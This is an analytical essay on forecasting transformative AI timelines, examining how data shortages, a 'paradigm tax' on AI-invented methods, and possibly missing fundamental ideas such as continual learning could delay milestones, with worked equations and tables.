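Training on many environments at once gives better results. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on about 2,000 tasks, selected from 10,000 involving 1,000 invented databases and the tools for using them. The training raised scores by 7.8 points on a separate test of tool use and by 9.8 points on one of simulated retail customer service. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in mathematics, physics, following instructions and software engineering after a model practised in a general-purpose simulated computer. Both papers show fairly limited transfer, from one kind of computer task to another, and no experiment has measured transfer to a real occupation.

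*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) suggests that training a model directly on a new field may not take much data. Adding open-ended conversations to a mathematics training set kept the gains in mathematics and produced most of the possible gains in conversation. For tasks with checkable answers, about 1,000 prompts were enough for most of the improvement. But the model's pre-training data probably already included plenty of both conversation and mathematics. A survey, *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), attributes the strong transfer among mathematics, code and science to the large amount of such material in pre-training data. If that is right, transfer is weakest for undocumented jobs, which have little data and need transfer most.

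Most of these experiments used much smaller models than the leading ones. Hu and colleagues found that larger models gained more in the field they were trained in than outside it, and that the gap between trained and untrained fields stayed about the same when they repeated their mathematics training with a second algorithm. A forecaster can therefore assume that training on one kind of task brings a small fraction of the benefit to unrelated tasks, perhaps 5% to 10%, and much more when the training is varied and the new task resembles it. These results are little evidence for or against Davidson's claim, because they measure how far one trained network's skills carry over, not how well a learning algorithm does when it starts from scratch in a new field.

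### Whether firms would share their data

Even an AI that learns extremely well needs access to workplaces. Forethought notes that business AI suppliers now attract customers by promising never to train on their data. A company whose advantage lies in its records has good reason to refuse to let AI developers train on them, since the resulting AI could work for its competitors.

Davidson thinks AI companies can pay firms enough to share their data. Data from many firms could be worth more to an AI company than any one firm could earn from its own, so the AI company could offer a firm more than its expected future profits, perhaps in shares. Alternatively, it could train a separate model for each firm and bar competitors from using it. He admits that executives may want to keep running their businesses, hold out for a better price or distrust the AI company, and that employees may resist being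 replaced. But he expects resistance in a competitive industry to collapse once one firm adopts AI successfully.

Exclusive deals make sample efficiency more important because they split up the data. If the 1,000 recorded workers are spread over 20 firms and each firm keeps its data private, each model learns from 50 people, or about 17 years of experience. That is enough only if the model needs at most 3 to 17 times as much experience as a person, compared with 67 to 333 times if the firms pooled their data.

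Many firms willing to share data have little ready to hand over. Factories often keep records on paper, in scanned forms or on unconnected machines. Two identical columns in a spreadsheet might be duplicates, or readings from two sensors that happened to agree that day, and only someone who knows the machine can tell which. AI can speed up the cleaning, but it cannot answer that question from the spreadsheet alone. Suppliers who combine such records for large companies also spend much of their time negotiating with departments that distrust each other or follow conflicting security rules.

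AI companies could avoid negotiating for data by running businesses themselves. Reed suggests they might build factories and hire workers to wear cameras, or take over whole industries one at a time. New firms can record everything from their first day, but they still have to find premises, staff and customers, so this approach is probably fastest in services that need little equipment.

### Estimates for each period and kind of work

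Until AI matches human researchers, AI companies have an unusual advantage in getting real-world data, because they are their own customers. They hold the code, experiments and internal discussions, and can watch their models fail at the actual work. Reed treats coding as the exception to his argument. Forecasters should therefore add little or no delay for real-world data when estimating when an automated coder will arrive. An AI that replaces the whole research staff needs more of this data. Skills transfer poorly, so developers may have to cover many parts of research separately, and it can take months to find out whether a judgment about which direction to pursue was right. A delay of between a few months and two years seems reasonable for this milestone, though no one has measured it.

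During a software intelligence explosion, almost all the necessary experience comes from computers the company already controls. Real-world data matters mainly because researchers might select a learning algorithm that is excellent for AI research but mediocre elsewhere. They might not notice until deployment, which would lengthen the delay in the last period. Other kinds of data shortage might still stop progress from accelerating.

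The delay in broad deployment depends on the kind of work. The estimates below are for AI that already matches human researchers and, except in the first row, learns about as efficiently as people.

| Kind of work | What it needs from the real world | Reasonable delay |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, mathematics and other work a computer can check | Little that developers lack | Up to a few months |
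| Office work with many practitioners | Recordings of the work and access to firms' systems | About a year in competitive industries, several years where firms refuse |
| Physical or safety-critical work | Supervised practice and long trials to prove reliability | Several years |
| Work whose results appear slowly or depend on other people's choices | Results after deployment | At least as long as the results take to appear |

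If AI does not become that efficient, most of these delays will be as long as the sceptics expect. Transformer gives their range as perhaps five years, perhaps 20 or longer. A forecaster who finds both sides plausible should keep the two cases separate instead of averaging them. If a one-year delay and a ten-year delay are equally likely, the average is 5.5 years, a delay that neither side expects.

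The definition of transformative AI determines which rows of the table matter. An AI that qualified by transforming a single science would need laboratories and factories but could ignore most office work. Under Karnofsky's test, which concerns the majority of jobs, the rows with slower feedback matter more. Work that takes decades to evaluate need not delay either milestone if enough of the economy gives faster feedback.

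## Putting data into the equations of a timelines model

The baseline equation has no term for data, so a forecaster who wants to account for a data shortage has to change the equation, add to it, or correct its result afterwards.

### How existing models treat data

Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors model, which bases its compute requirement on the human brain, has no data term. Epoch AI explains in its summary of the model that she treats compute as a key bottleneck partly because it gives forecasters something concrete to measure. Karnofsky wrote on his blog, Cold Takes, that the model treats computing power as the only major obstacle. He thought it probably wasn't, which could make the model's dates too early.

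Defenders of the model replied that a developer who can spend billions of dollars on one training run can also pay to collect the data for some transformative task. Critics thought language models had been a lucky case because so much text already existed for them to predict. For anything more general, nobody knew which datasets or environments to include in a cost estimate.

Bio Anchors' dates now look too late, even though the model left data out. They centred on the 2050s, which is no longer plausible according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, built for Open Philanthropy, had a similar problem. It originally predicted full automation of the economy in about 2040, with effective compute growing about 2.5-fold a year. A later update used Epoch AI's measurements to raise that growth to about 12-fold, and also raised the estimate of how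 much research AI could already automate. Together, these changes brought the date forward to around 2030. Errors in the other inputs can easily be larger than the effect of ignoring data.

Davidson's model multiplies three quantities to get the effective compute of the largest training run:

E = software × (operations per dollar) × (dollars spent)

Davidson estimated that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them. The median simulation crosses that gap in about three years. One limitation he lists is that the model includes software and compute as inputs but not data or environments. Epoch AI's GATE model sets its compute requirement in the same way and also turns research effort into software efficiency, so data can enter only through software efficiency.

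The AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, starts from METR's measurements of time horizons, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, rather than from comparisons with the brain. It extrapolates these measurements and relies on a guess at how long a horizon an automated coder would need. Software efficiency in the model grows with coding labour, research taste and the compute available for experiments. The model's builders acknowledge that they implicitly assume data progress is proportional to algorithmic progress, and that data could be more or less of a bottleneck than this assumption implies.

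### Leaving data inside software efficiency

The simplest way to handle data is to keep E = C × A and treat better data as part of A, as the AI Futures forecasters do. This is a stronger assumption than it looks. Let s be the share of software progress, on a logarithmic scale, that came from better data. If data keeps pace, improvements in data alone must multiply software efficiency each year by

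q = a^s

where a is the yearly growth of software efficiency. With Kwa's estimate of 5-fold growth, q is 2.2 if data accounts for half of the gains and 2.9 if it accounts for two-thirds. A three-year forecast then assumes that developers will improve their data enough to save 11 to 25 times as much compute as today's data does.

One reason to extrapolate the trend without a data term is that developers have so far found replacements when one kind of data ran short. Forethought gives the example of 2025, when a lack of good internet text made progress slower than it would have been with more, but reinforcement learning kept the overall pace up. Adding a data term also requires guesses, and a forecaster whose guesses are poor may be more accurate just extrapolating the trend.

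The weakness is that a forecaster who learns something about data, such as that specialists have become scarce, can only change the growth rate of A as a whole. The recent trend may also include gains that developers can't repeat. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures Model's builders, thinks a plausible reason for faster progress since 2024 is that companies rapidly scaled up reinforcement learning from a small base. They cannot keep scaling it that fast once it uses most of their training compute, so he expected growth to fall back towards its long-run average.

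### Separating data quality from methods

A forecaster can split software efficiency into methods, M, and data quality, Q, and give each its own growth rate:

E(t) = C(t) × M(t) × Q(t), with Q(t) = q^t until it reaches a ceiling, Q_max

Both M and Q are measured in compute saved and equal 1 today. The natural choice for the ceiling is the human-quality ceiling, the best data that experts can easily supply. If data reaches its ceiling before the milestone, the wait is

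T = (log(E* / E(0)) − log Q_max) ÷ log(c × m)

where c and m are the yearly growth of compute and methods. The table applies this to the thousandfold increase in effective compute used to illustrate the baseline equation, which would take 2.7 years if data kept pace.

| Data's share of software gains | Data stops improving now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-half | 3.9 years | 3.5 years | 3.0 years |
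| Two-thirds | 4.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years |

Even if data progress stopped immediately, the delay in this case would be at most 1.9 years, because compute would keep growing and methods would keep improving. The delay is longer for more distant milestones. If data accounts for two-thirds of the gains, a halt now would lengthen the wait for a millionfold increase from 5.4 years to 9.3.

A complete halt is also too pessimistic, since Forethought expects data quality to keep improving above the ceiling, but more slowly. If data accounts for half of the gains and its yearly improvement falls today from 2.2-fold to 1.5-fold, the thousandfold increase takes 3.2 years.

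This version is easy to use and makes the assumption about data visible. Its main weakness is the evidence for s. The gains from data and from training recipes overlapped in the Dwarkesh Podcast experiment, so multiplying M by Q overstates the combined gain if their growth rates come from separate experiments. The product of the two growth rates should equal the measured total.

Nobody has measured Q_max either, and it probably differs between skills. A single ceiling also can't represent missing coverage, since Q only measures improvements to the kinds of data developers already have.

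### Making data a separate input

If compute and data can partly replace each other, a forecaster can combine them with a constant-elasticity function, which economists use to describe how labour and machinery jointly produce output:

E = [a × (C × A)^ρ + (1 − a) × D^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here a is a weight between 0 and 1 instead of a growth rate, and ρ sets how easily one input replaces the other. At ρ = 1 the inputs are perfect substitutes. At ρ = 0 the function becomes (C × A)^a × D^(1−a), so more of either input always helps. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, E approaches the smaller of the two inputs, so when data is the smaller one, extra compute is useless without more data.

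Both inputs to the function must be in the same unit, and the most convenient choice is to define D as the amount of effective compute that the available data can support. If D always equals C × A, then E equals C × A for any value of ρ. The function therefore includes the AI Futures Model's assumption as a special case and gives a different result only when data falls behind.

If ρ is negative and D stops growing, no amount of compute can raise E above D × (1 − a)^(1/ρ). The table gives that limit with equal weights, and how long E takes to grow a thousandfold if C × A starts equal to D and grows 13-fold a year.

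| ρ | Highest E with fixed data | Wait if D grows 3-fold a year | Wait if D grows 9-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 3.8 years | 2.9 years |
| −0.2 | 32 × D | 4.3 years | 2.9 years |
| −0.4 | 5.7 × D | 4.8 years | 2.9 years |
| −1 | 2 × D | 5.7 years | 3.0 years |
| Minus infinity | D | 6.3 years | 3.1 years |

The two growth rates in the table could describe the same purchases. Expert data and environments seem to be growing two- to fourfold a year. If the data needed grows only as the square root of compute, as it does for pre-training text, then three times as much data supports nine times as much compute, and data barely delays the forecast. If three times as much data supports only three times as much compute, the delay is between one and 3.6 years. Nobody has measured which relationship holds for demonstrations or environments, and the choice between them affects the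 forecast more than ρ does.

Estimates of ρ come from other fields. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an essay that applies the same function to research labour and compute, gives a range of −1.2 to −0.15 from studies of labour and capital. The essay gives several reasons to expect a higher value in AI research. Economists usually measured ρ where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas a forecaster would extrapolate across several orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods are also closer to zero, perhaps because firms reorganise production around whichever input is plentiful. AI developers do something similar when they use spare compute to generate data. The essay's own estimate for labour and compute is between −0.2 and 0. The value for data might be similar, but this is only an analogy.

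The scaling law for text offers a more direct check. With text fixed at 300 trillion tokens, the law as Besiroglu and colleagues re-fitted it limits a developer to the equivalent of about 80 times more compute. The constant-elasticity function gives the same limit when ρ = −0.16, but the two disagree below that limit. If a developer uses 100 times more compute on a larger model, the gain is equivalent to about 25 times more compute under the scaling law but only about 7 times under the function. Under the scaling law, compute replaces missing text almost perfectly at first and then hardly at all, a pattern that no single value of ρ with equal weights can describe.

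A commenter on the essay also objects that the function treats its inputs symmetrically, so a low ρ implies that unlimited labour or unlimited compute would achieve little alone. Yet the compute available for AI experiments had grown about 100 million-fold in 13 years, while human labour on frontier research had grown 1,000 to 10,000-fold. With a low ρ, compute should have stopped helping long ago unless labour was very plentiful at the start. The same problem affects data, because the table assumes that data and compute are balanced today. If developers have unused data in some field, the shortage there starts later.

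This form suits a forecaster who thinks more compute can make up for some missing data but not all of it. It produces a more gradual slowdown than a fixed ceiling does. But the forecaster has to estimate ρ, the weight a, the starting balance and the conversion from examples to compute, with very little evidence for any of them.

### Giving each kind of work its own requirement

Some shortages depend on time more than on spending. A developer who needs records of six-month projects must wait six months for the first complete one. If a kind of work needs n records, each lasting h years, and w people record at once, the collection time is

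G = h × (n ÷ w), rounding n ÷ w up to a whole number

If 20,000 projects each take one person six months, 5,000 people would finish them in two years and 20,000 people would finish them in six months. A larger workforce couldn't finish any sooner.

The effect on the forecast depends on when collection starts. If the compute needed for the work arrives after T years, then

ready date = the larger of T and G, if collection starts now

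ready date = T + G, if it starts only once the compute is available

With T = 2.7 years and G = 2 years, early collection causes no delay, while late collection delays the date to 4.7 years. Davidson's argument about a market for data supports an early start, because companies can see which data they will need and begin paying for it. Reed's argument supports a late start, because for many jobs nobody will know what the data should contain until a capable model has tried the work and failed.

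The critics who raised the shortage of long-project records as a problem for the AI 2027 scenario built a random simulation of the resulting delay. It uses rough answers to questions they thought were still open, such as how many records a model needs, whether existing company archives would be enough and whether poor-quality projects would teach bad habits. They also asked whether each longer time horizon would need a new round of collection. If it did, the G terms would add up, and a chain of projects lasting six months, one year and two years would take at least 3.5 years to record.

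A forecaster can repeat the calculation for each kind of work and date transformative AI to when enough of the economy is ready. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of jobs involve work a computer can check, 35% are office work, 35% are physical or safety-critical work, and the remaining 20% involve work whose results are slow to appear. If these become ready 0.25, 1, 5 and 10 years, respectively, after AI matches human researchers, most jobs are ready after five years. If office work were 42% of jobs and physical or safety-critical work 28%, most would be ready after one year.

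That sensitivity is the main weakness. Changing the made-up weights by seven percentage points moves the date by four years, and the jump occurs exactly at the threshold in Karnofsky's majority test. Forecasters can reduce the problem by drawing both the weights and the delays at random, or by reporting the date for several thresholds. The approach also ignores transfer between jobs, which would shorten later rounds of data collection once a model has learned similar work.

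Even so, this is the only form that directly represents missing coverage. It suits the period of broad deployment, when some shortages may last a few months and others several years. It adds little for the automated coder, because AI companies already hold most of the relevant records.

### Adjusting the result by judgement

A forecaster can also leave the model alone and move its output:

adjusted date = model date + Δ

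In December 2025, Eli Lifland, who helped build the AI Futures Model, adjusted its forecast partly to account for data bottlenecks. With his parameters, the model's median for the arrival of an automated coder was late 2030, but his own median was mid-2032. His two main reasons for the later date were possible data bottlenecks and the likelihood that the model had limitations and mistakes he didn't know about. He guessed that modelling data would lengthen timelines "a bit", at least where developers can't fully rely on synthetic data. He didn't say how much of the 1.5-year shift was for data, but it was at most the full 1.5 years if none of his other adjustments shortened the timeline.

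He also widened the range of dates, moving the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. A wider range fits a data shortage that may never appear better than a uniform shift does. For example, adding five years to a random 30% of simulated dates raises the average by the same amount as adding a year and a half to all of them, but it leaves most dates unchanged and makes late dates much more likely.

Judgement can include considerations that nobody has managed to put into an equation, and Lifland has some evidence that his is useful. His earlier model gave a median of December 2028 for a similar milestone, the superhuman coder, but he distrusted the model and set his own forecast at 2030. He later thought 2030 looked more accurate, though he was judging his own correction and the milestone hasn't arrived. Other people can't test or reproduce such adjustments. Kokotajlo also pushed his median back,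 from 2029 to 2030, but he didn't attribute any specific part of that year to data. He named data efficiency as one of the more plausible limits of current methods, but said companies might make up for it by learning from their whole fleet of deployed AI agents.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that by April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. None of the listed reasons concerned data. They had added newly tested models, switched to METR's revised measurements, and estimated that time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

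In about three months, new evidence moved Lifland's median earlier by roughly as much as his entire December adjustment had moved it later. The data adjustment could still be right, because the new benchmark results reflect progress developers made with the data they had, and coding has better data than almost any other work. These results are decent evidence that data was not holding back coding much in early 2026, but weak evidence about research taste or office work.

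A model can combine any of these forms as long as it counts each shortage only once. For example, a forecaster can cap data quality for the years before automated research and add collection times for the years after deployment, because these are different problems. Adding another year "for data" based on judgement would count at least one of them twice. Lifland's adjustment is appropriate because his model doesn't otherwise account for data.

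### The paradigm tax

Forethought does not expect the quantity of data to be important once AI has automated AI research, because a software intelligence explosion by definition happens with roughly constant compute. Researchers can reuse the same data in each experiment, and a developer with a fixed amount of compute couldn't train on ever more data. A constant-elasticity function with D measured in tokens would therefore predict a bottleneck that might not exist.

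The most important shortage would be in what the data covers. Forethought expects AI to match human researchers while still being much less sample-efficient. AI would compensate with speed, numbers and a huge body of human writing about current methods.

A method that AI invents would have no such body of writing. Neither would new programming languages or new ways of organising research, which would also make existing training environments less relevant. Forethought calls the loss of skill the "paradigm tax". An AI could be as good as people at improving the systems it learned about, but worse than people at improving the systems it creates. Forethought compares this with physics, where people now understand general relativity far better than Einstein did in 1917.

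Companies could meet the tax by generating many varied examples, improving sample efficiency or letting models work with more material in context. They could also avoid it by adopting only methods close to existing ones, but that would rule out some of the most promising research. Either way, progress is slower than it would be without the tax.

Forethought's figures give an idea of the stakes. It supposes that at parity with human researchers, AI would make the research labour ten times larger, and that labour accounts for about half of software progress. That gives a speed-up of

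10^0.5 ≈ 3.2

A tax that makes each improvement take 50% longer would reduce the speed-up to about 2.1. Progress would still be faster than before automation.

Forethought also thinks the tax might disappear once an AI's learning algorithm is as sample-efficient as a person's. Human researchers start with little experience of a new method too, and an AI could read everything about it at once and practise it in thousands of parallel copies, so it should learn the method faster than they do. Until AIs reach that efficiency, Forethought assumes that human researchers would still do the parts of the work with the least data.

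Reed raised a different objection, telling Transformer that he expects even very good automated researchers to be weaker at coming up with new paradigms. If so, each step would take longer even without a tax, and the tax would apply to fewer new methods.

### Whether progress still accelerates

Forethought makes the same argument about the tax as about the human-quality ceiling. Every new method starts without a body of human writing, so Forethought expects the tax to be about the same each time and progress to keep accelerating. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how the tax changes from one step to the next.

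Suppose the first step takes 6 months and each later step takes 0.7 times as long as the one before. The total over many steps approaches

6 ÷ (1 − 0.7) = 20 months

A constant 50% tax makes the first step 9 months and leaves the ratio at 0.7, so the total is 9 ÷ 0.3 = 30 months. Now let the tax multiplier, which starts at 1.5, grow by a factor g at each step. The ratio between steps becomes 0.7 × g, and the total is

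9 ÷ (1 − 0.7 × g)

as long as 0.7 × g is below 1.

| Tax | First three steps (months) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6, 4.2, 2.9 | 20 months |
| 50%, with the multiplier shrinking by 10% a step until the tax is gone | 9, 5.7, 3.6 | 25 months |
| 50% throughout | 9, 6.3, 4.4 | 30 months |
| 50%, with the multiplier growing by 10% a step | 9, 6.9, 5.3 | 39 months |
| 50%, with the multiplier growing by 20% a step | 9, 7.6, 6.4 | 56 months |
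| 50%, with the multiplier growing by 50% a step | 9, 9.5, 9.9 | No limit |

In the last row, the ratio is 1.05, so each step takes 5% longer than the one before. Ten steps would take more than nine years, compared with about two and a half under a constant tax. Acceleration ends when the tax grows by about 43% a step, because 0.7 × 1.43 is about 1.

Forethought's claim is therefore correct if the tax is constant or grows slowly. Its guess that data problems would at most double the length of the explosion is less robust, because an initial tax of 50% that grows by only 11% a step would more than double it.

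The first new methods will probably resemble the Transformer, so much of the human writing will still apply to them. Later methods will probably have less in common with the Transformer, so the tax would rise for a few steps and level off once that writing was useless. If the multipliers were 1, 1.5 and then 2 from the third step onwards, the first four steps would take 6, 6.3, 5.9 and 4.1 months. Progress would barely accelerate for more than a year and then clearly speed up, and all the steps together would take about 32 months.

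AI researchers would have a strong incentive to improve sample efficiency, which would shrink the tax at every later step. But generating new examples uses compute, which stays roughly fixed, and checking those examples may get harder as the methods get more advanced. No experiment has measured the size of the tax or how it changes.

Forethought describes a model in which limits on data quality shorten the explosion instead of lengthening it. In this model, data gets gradually harder to improve as it approaches the human-quality ceiling, so past progress already includes a growing drag, which stops growing at the ceiling. If that drag made each step 10% longer relative to the last, the underlying ratio would be 0.7 ÷ 1.1 = 0.64, and an explosion that started at the ceiling would take 16.5 months instead of 20. Davidson prefers the version with a single slowdown because he thinks the change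 from collecting data from experts to constructing it from scratch is fairly abrupt.

The untaxed ratio matters more than any of this. The ratio of about 0.7 comes from the forecasters' earlier model for AI 2027. If only research taste improves, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last in the median simulation of the AI Futures Model. Doublings get faster in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in the earlier model. The newer model also includes growing compute, which can keep progress fast even when better research taste alone doesn't. In most simulations, though, a tax would prolong an explosion that better research taste alone was not accelerating.

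A related problem could also stop the acceleration, though Forethought classifies it as a shortage of compute. Some improvements in methods work better, or only work, when developers train with more compute and more data. If software progress would be half as fast with training compute held constant, the estimated returns to software research would also halve, for example from 1.5, which implies acceleration, to 0.75, which does not. A forecaster who includes this effect should apply it to the untaxed steps and keep it separate from the paradigm tax.

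A constant 50% tax is a reasonable central assumption, with a range of −10% to +20% a step for growth in the multiplier. With an untaxed ratio of 0.7, this gives a central total of 30 months and a range of 25 to 56. The range extends further above the central estimate because a shrinking tax can remove at most the 10 months that a constant tax adds, while a growing tax can add far more.

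## Adding the chance that a fundamental idea is missing

The equations so far assume that enough compute and data of the present kind will eventually produce transformative AI, so a shortage only delays it. Trent Kannegieter questioned this assumption in a comment to Davidson, whose Full Takeoff Model assumes that 2020 algorithms would be powerful enough given enough compute. Kannegieter thinks the field still needs a major breakthrough or two. If he is right, the required level of effective compute, E*, is infinite until that happens, and increasing E(t) another thousandfold does not bring transformative AI any closer.

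Forecasters also can't extrapolate the date of a discovery from the growth of compute. A developer who buys more chips knows their price, their delivery date and roughly what it will get from them. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in late 2025, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that companies like scaling because it is a low-risk way to invest, while research offers no such assurance. Patel says he has no idea whether one of the best-known open problems should take 5, 10 or 50 years. A forecaster therefore has to estimate the chance that an idea is missing and how fast researchers find ideas of that kind.

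### The candidates

Continual learning is the ability to keep learning from work after release. Language models lack it because their parameters normally stay fixed after training. Training a model further on something new can overwrite what it already knew. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (2026) traces it to experiments on tiny networks more than 35 years ago.

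Models do learn within a session, from the text in front of them. Patel compared this with learning during training when he interviewed Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, in October 2025. In Llama 3-70B, training stores about 0.07 bits in the parameters per token, while each token in a session adds about 320 kilobytes of working memory, a 35-million-fold difference. Karpathy likened the parameters to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago. The working memory is far more precise, but it does not change the parameters.

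Karpathy told Patel, in *AGI is still a decade away*, that AI agents could not yet replace an employee, partly because you can't tell them something and expect them to remember it. He thought it would take about ten years to fix this and their other weaknesses. His complaint that agents simply don't work is now dated, since he made it before the coding models that led Kokotajlo to bring his forecast forward. His complaint about memory is less dated. In March 2026, Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik published a paper on why AI systems stop learning once people start using them. According to The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*, they propose combining learning by observation with learning by trial and error, with a controller that decides when to use each.

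There has been some progress on continual learning. Google Research's Nested Learning updates different parts of a network at different speeds. The fast parts handle the immediate context and the slow parts hold stable knowledge. A prototype beat a standard Transformer on tests of language modelling and common-sense reasoning. However, Gabe Goodhart, an IBM engineer quoted in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, said the results do not resolve forgetting. He added that users trust a model partly because its behaviour is consistent from day to day. NYU Center for Data Science's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes a robot's model of its surroundings that adapts while it plans. LeCun helped design the model, which can adjust when, for example, an object weighs less than expected. Both systems are research prototypes and provide little evidence about whether the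 same methods would work in a leading language model.

Human-level sample efficiency is another candidate for the missing idea. Patel had calculated from word counts that humans are at least 50,000 times more efficient than models during training. By June 2026, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he put the gap at about a million-fold. Sutskever argues that a head start from evolution can't explain the whole gap, because people also learn mathematics and programming reliably.

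Sutskever considers broad generalisation the most fundamental problem, and told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared a student who excels at competitive programming after 10,000 hours of practice with one who does well after 100. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and he thinks models are a more extreme version of the first. He also suspects that developers design training environments with benchmarks in mind, which would explain why models do better on tests than in practice. In one of his examples, a model fixes a bug by introducing another, then brings back the first when asked to fix the second.

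Sutskever expects a system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years. He does not think a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and he describes the field as returning to an age of research like the one from 2012 to 2020.

LeCun goes further and rejects language models as a route to human-level AI. In a May 2025 interview quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that making them larger would not be enough. At Davos in January 2026 he argued that language models have succeeded "because language is easy", as Fortune (2026) reported, and that the physical world is much harder. He wants systems that plan by predicting the results of each possible action. In April, according to Brown University (2026), he called the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS".

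Reed thinks the main thing missing is data, and doubts that a better learning method would supply it. He does agree with Sutskever that models generalise poorly, and cites some that can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but lose at tic-tac-toe. He adds that if reinforcement learning generalised well, AI companies should have been able to show it after more than a year of heavy investment.

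None of these people is neutral. SSI has raised $3 billion to pursue a different technical approach, and LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build the systems he recommends. People who expect the gaps to close soon often work for companies that sell language models. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in August 2025 that continual learning might be easier than it seems. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that researchers would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

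### Why the ideas may be unnecessary, or come quickly

Kokotajlo is unimpressed by most claims about the limits of current methods, because deep learning has overcome one supposed limit after another for ten years. He makes an exception for continual learning and data efficiency. He would not be surprised if progress on these has covered only a small part of the distance to human level, though he also thinks human level on either could be a few years away.

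His main reply is that AI companies may not need these ideas to automate their own research. They could learn from all their deployed agents and train something like today's systems on far more varied environments, including much longer tasks. Large collections of notes, frequent parameter updates and quickly built new environments might make up for the lack of continual learning. He expects the missing ideas to follow soon after AI speeds up research.

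Patel's June essay presents the same argument as AI companies might make it. Training is a one-off cost that developers spread over billions of sessions, so wasteful training matters little if the model learns well within a session. People often say a new employee takes six months to become productive, so a model that could hold six months of experience in its working memory might need no lasting change to its parameters.

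He also gives a reason to doubt that more training will be enough. It is easy to check whether a model has used a computer to order something online, yet models have improved at this much more slowly than at coding. Patel thinks an underrated reason is that developers can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project, but can't send a thousand agents through the same checkout on Amazon. Training needs tasks that have clear results and that a model can repeat in bulk.

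Davidson told Transformer that AI will probably need new paradigms to become sample-efficient, but that automated researchers would find them quickly. He and Sutskever both take human learning as proof that a solution exists, though Sutskever adds that human neurons may do more computation than researchers think, in which case copying human-level learning would take more computation too.

Human learning doesn't show how soon anyone will find that solution, so Davidson's expectation about speed depends on automated researchers being good at finding new paradigms, which Reed doubts. It also depends on AI being able to automate research without the missing idea. If automating research requires the idea, only human researchers with AI assistance will be looking for it.

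Most of the disagreement is about timing. According to Transformer, both sides broadly agree that artificial general intelligence requires new discoveries, but they disagree about whether those discoveries will take months or many years.

### The discovery-rate model

Let F(t) be the probability that compute and data alone would produce transformative AI by year t, taken from any of the models above. Let p be the probability that a fundamental idea is also needed, and λ the rate of discovery per year. If the rate is constant, the probability that nobody has found the idea after t years is e^(−λt). The forecast becomes

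P(by t) = F(t) × [1 − p + p(1 − e^(−λt))]

The bracket is the probability that no missing idea is blocking progress in year t. Either no new idea was needed, which has probability 1 − p, or one was needed and someone has found it. The bracket simplifies to 1 − p × e^(−λt).

A rate of 0.1 means an average wait of 10 years and a median wait of 6.9. Multiplying by F(t) assumes that the search is independent of scaling and runs alongside it, so whichever finishes later sets the date.

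To see the effect, suppose F rises in a straight line from zero now to 100% in ten years.

| Assumption | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| No idea needed | 5.0 years | 9.0 years |
| p = 0.5, λ = 0.2 | 5.9 years | 9.7 years |
| p = 0.5, λ = 0.1 | 6.7 years | 16.1 years |
| p = 0.5, λ = 0.05 | 7.6 years | 32.2 years |
| p = 1, λ = 0.1 | 8.6 years | 23.0 years |

A 50% chance that a fundamental idea is missing delays the median by one to three years but can more than triple the 90th percentile. This is because compute is no longer an obstacle after ten years in this example, so all the remaining delay comes from the missing idea.

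Developers also need time to turn a discovery into a working product. Patel reminded Sutskever that the Transformer became standard only after researchers had tested it with more and more compute. If development takes two years, the forecaster replaces t with t − 2 in the exponential, and the bracket equals 1 − p for the first two years. With p = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, the median rises from 6.7 to 7.1 years and the 90th percentile from 16.1 to 18.1.

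p depends on the milestone. Kokotajlo's argument is strongest for the automated coder, because coding has plenty of data, reliable graders and fast recent progress, so a p of 10% to 20% seems reasonable for that milestone. For Karpathy's imagined employee, or Karnofsky's test of the majority of jobs, 50% to 80% is easier to defend, since even Davidson expects to need new paradigms. These are judgements, and a reader who trusts LeCun would put p near 100% in both cases.

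The forecaster must also avoid counting the same discoveries twice. Past growth in software efficiency includes the Transformer and reasoning models, so a forecast that extends the trend already assumes that researchers will keep having ideas of that size. The probability p should cover only ideas beyond those the trend assumes. Kokotajlo has raised the alternative of giving new paradigms a yearly chance of changing the slope of the trend. That method suits ideas that speed progress up, while the equation above is better for ideas without which progress would stop short.

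### Several ideas in sequence

If the goal requires k ideas, each of which researchers can look for only after finding the one before, the waiting times add up. With the same rate λ for each, their total follows a gamma distribution:

P(all found by t) = 1 − e^(−λt) × [1 + λt + (λt)²/2! + … + (λt)^(k−1)/(k−1)!]

For k = 1, only the first term in the bracket remains, so the formula reduces to the exponential. The formula replaces 1 − e^(−λt) in the forecast. If researchers can look for all the ideas at once, the probability is instead (1 − e^(−λt))^k. The table uses λ = 0.2, an average of five years per idea.

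| Years from now | One idea | Two in sequence | Two at once | Three in sequence | Three at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63% | 26% | 40% | 8% | 25% |
| 10 | 86% | 59% | 75% | 32% | 65% |
| 20 | 98% | 91% | 96% | 76% | 95% |

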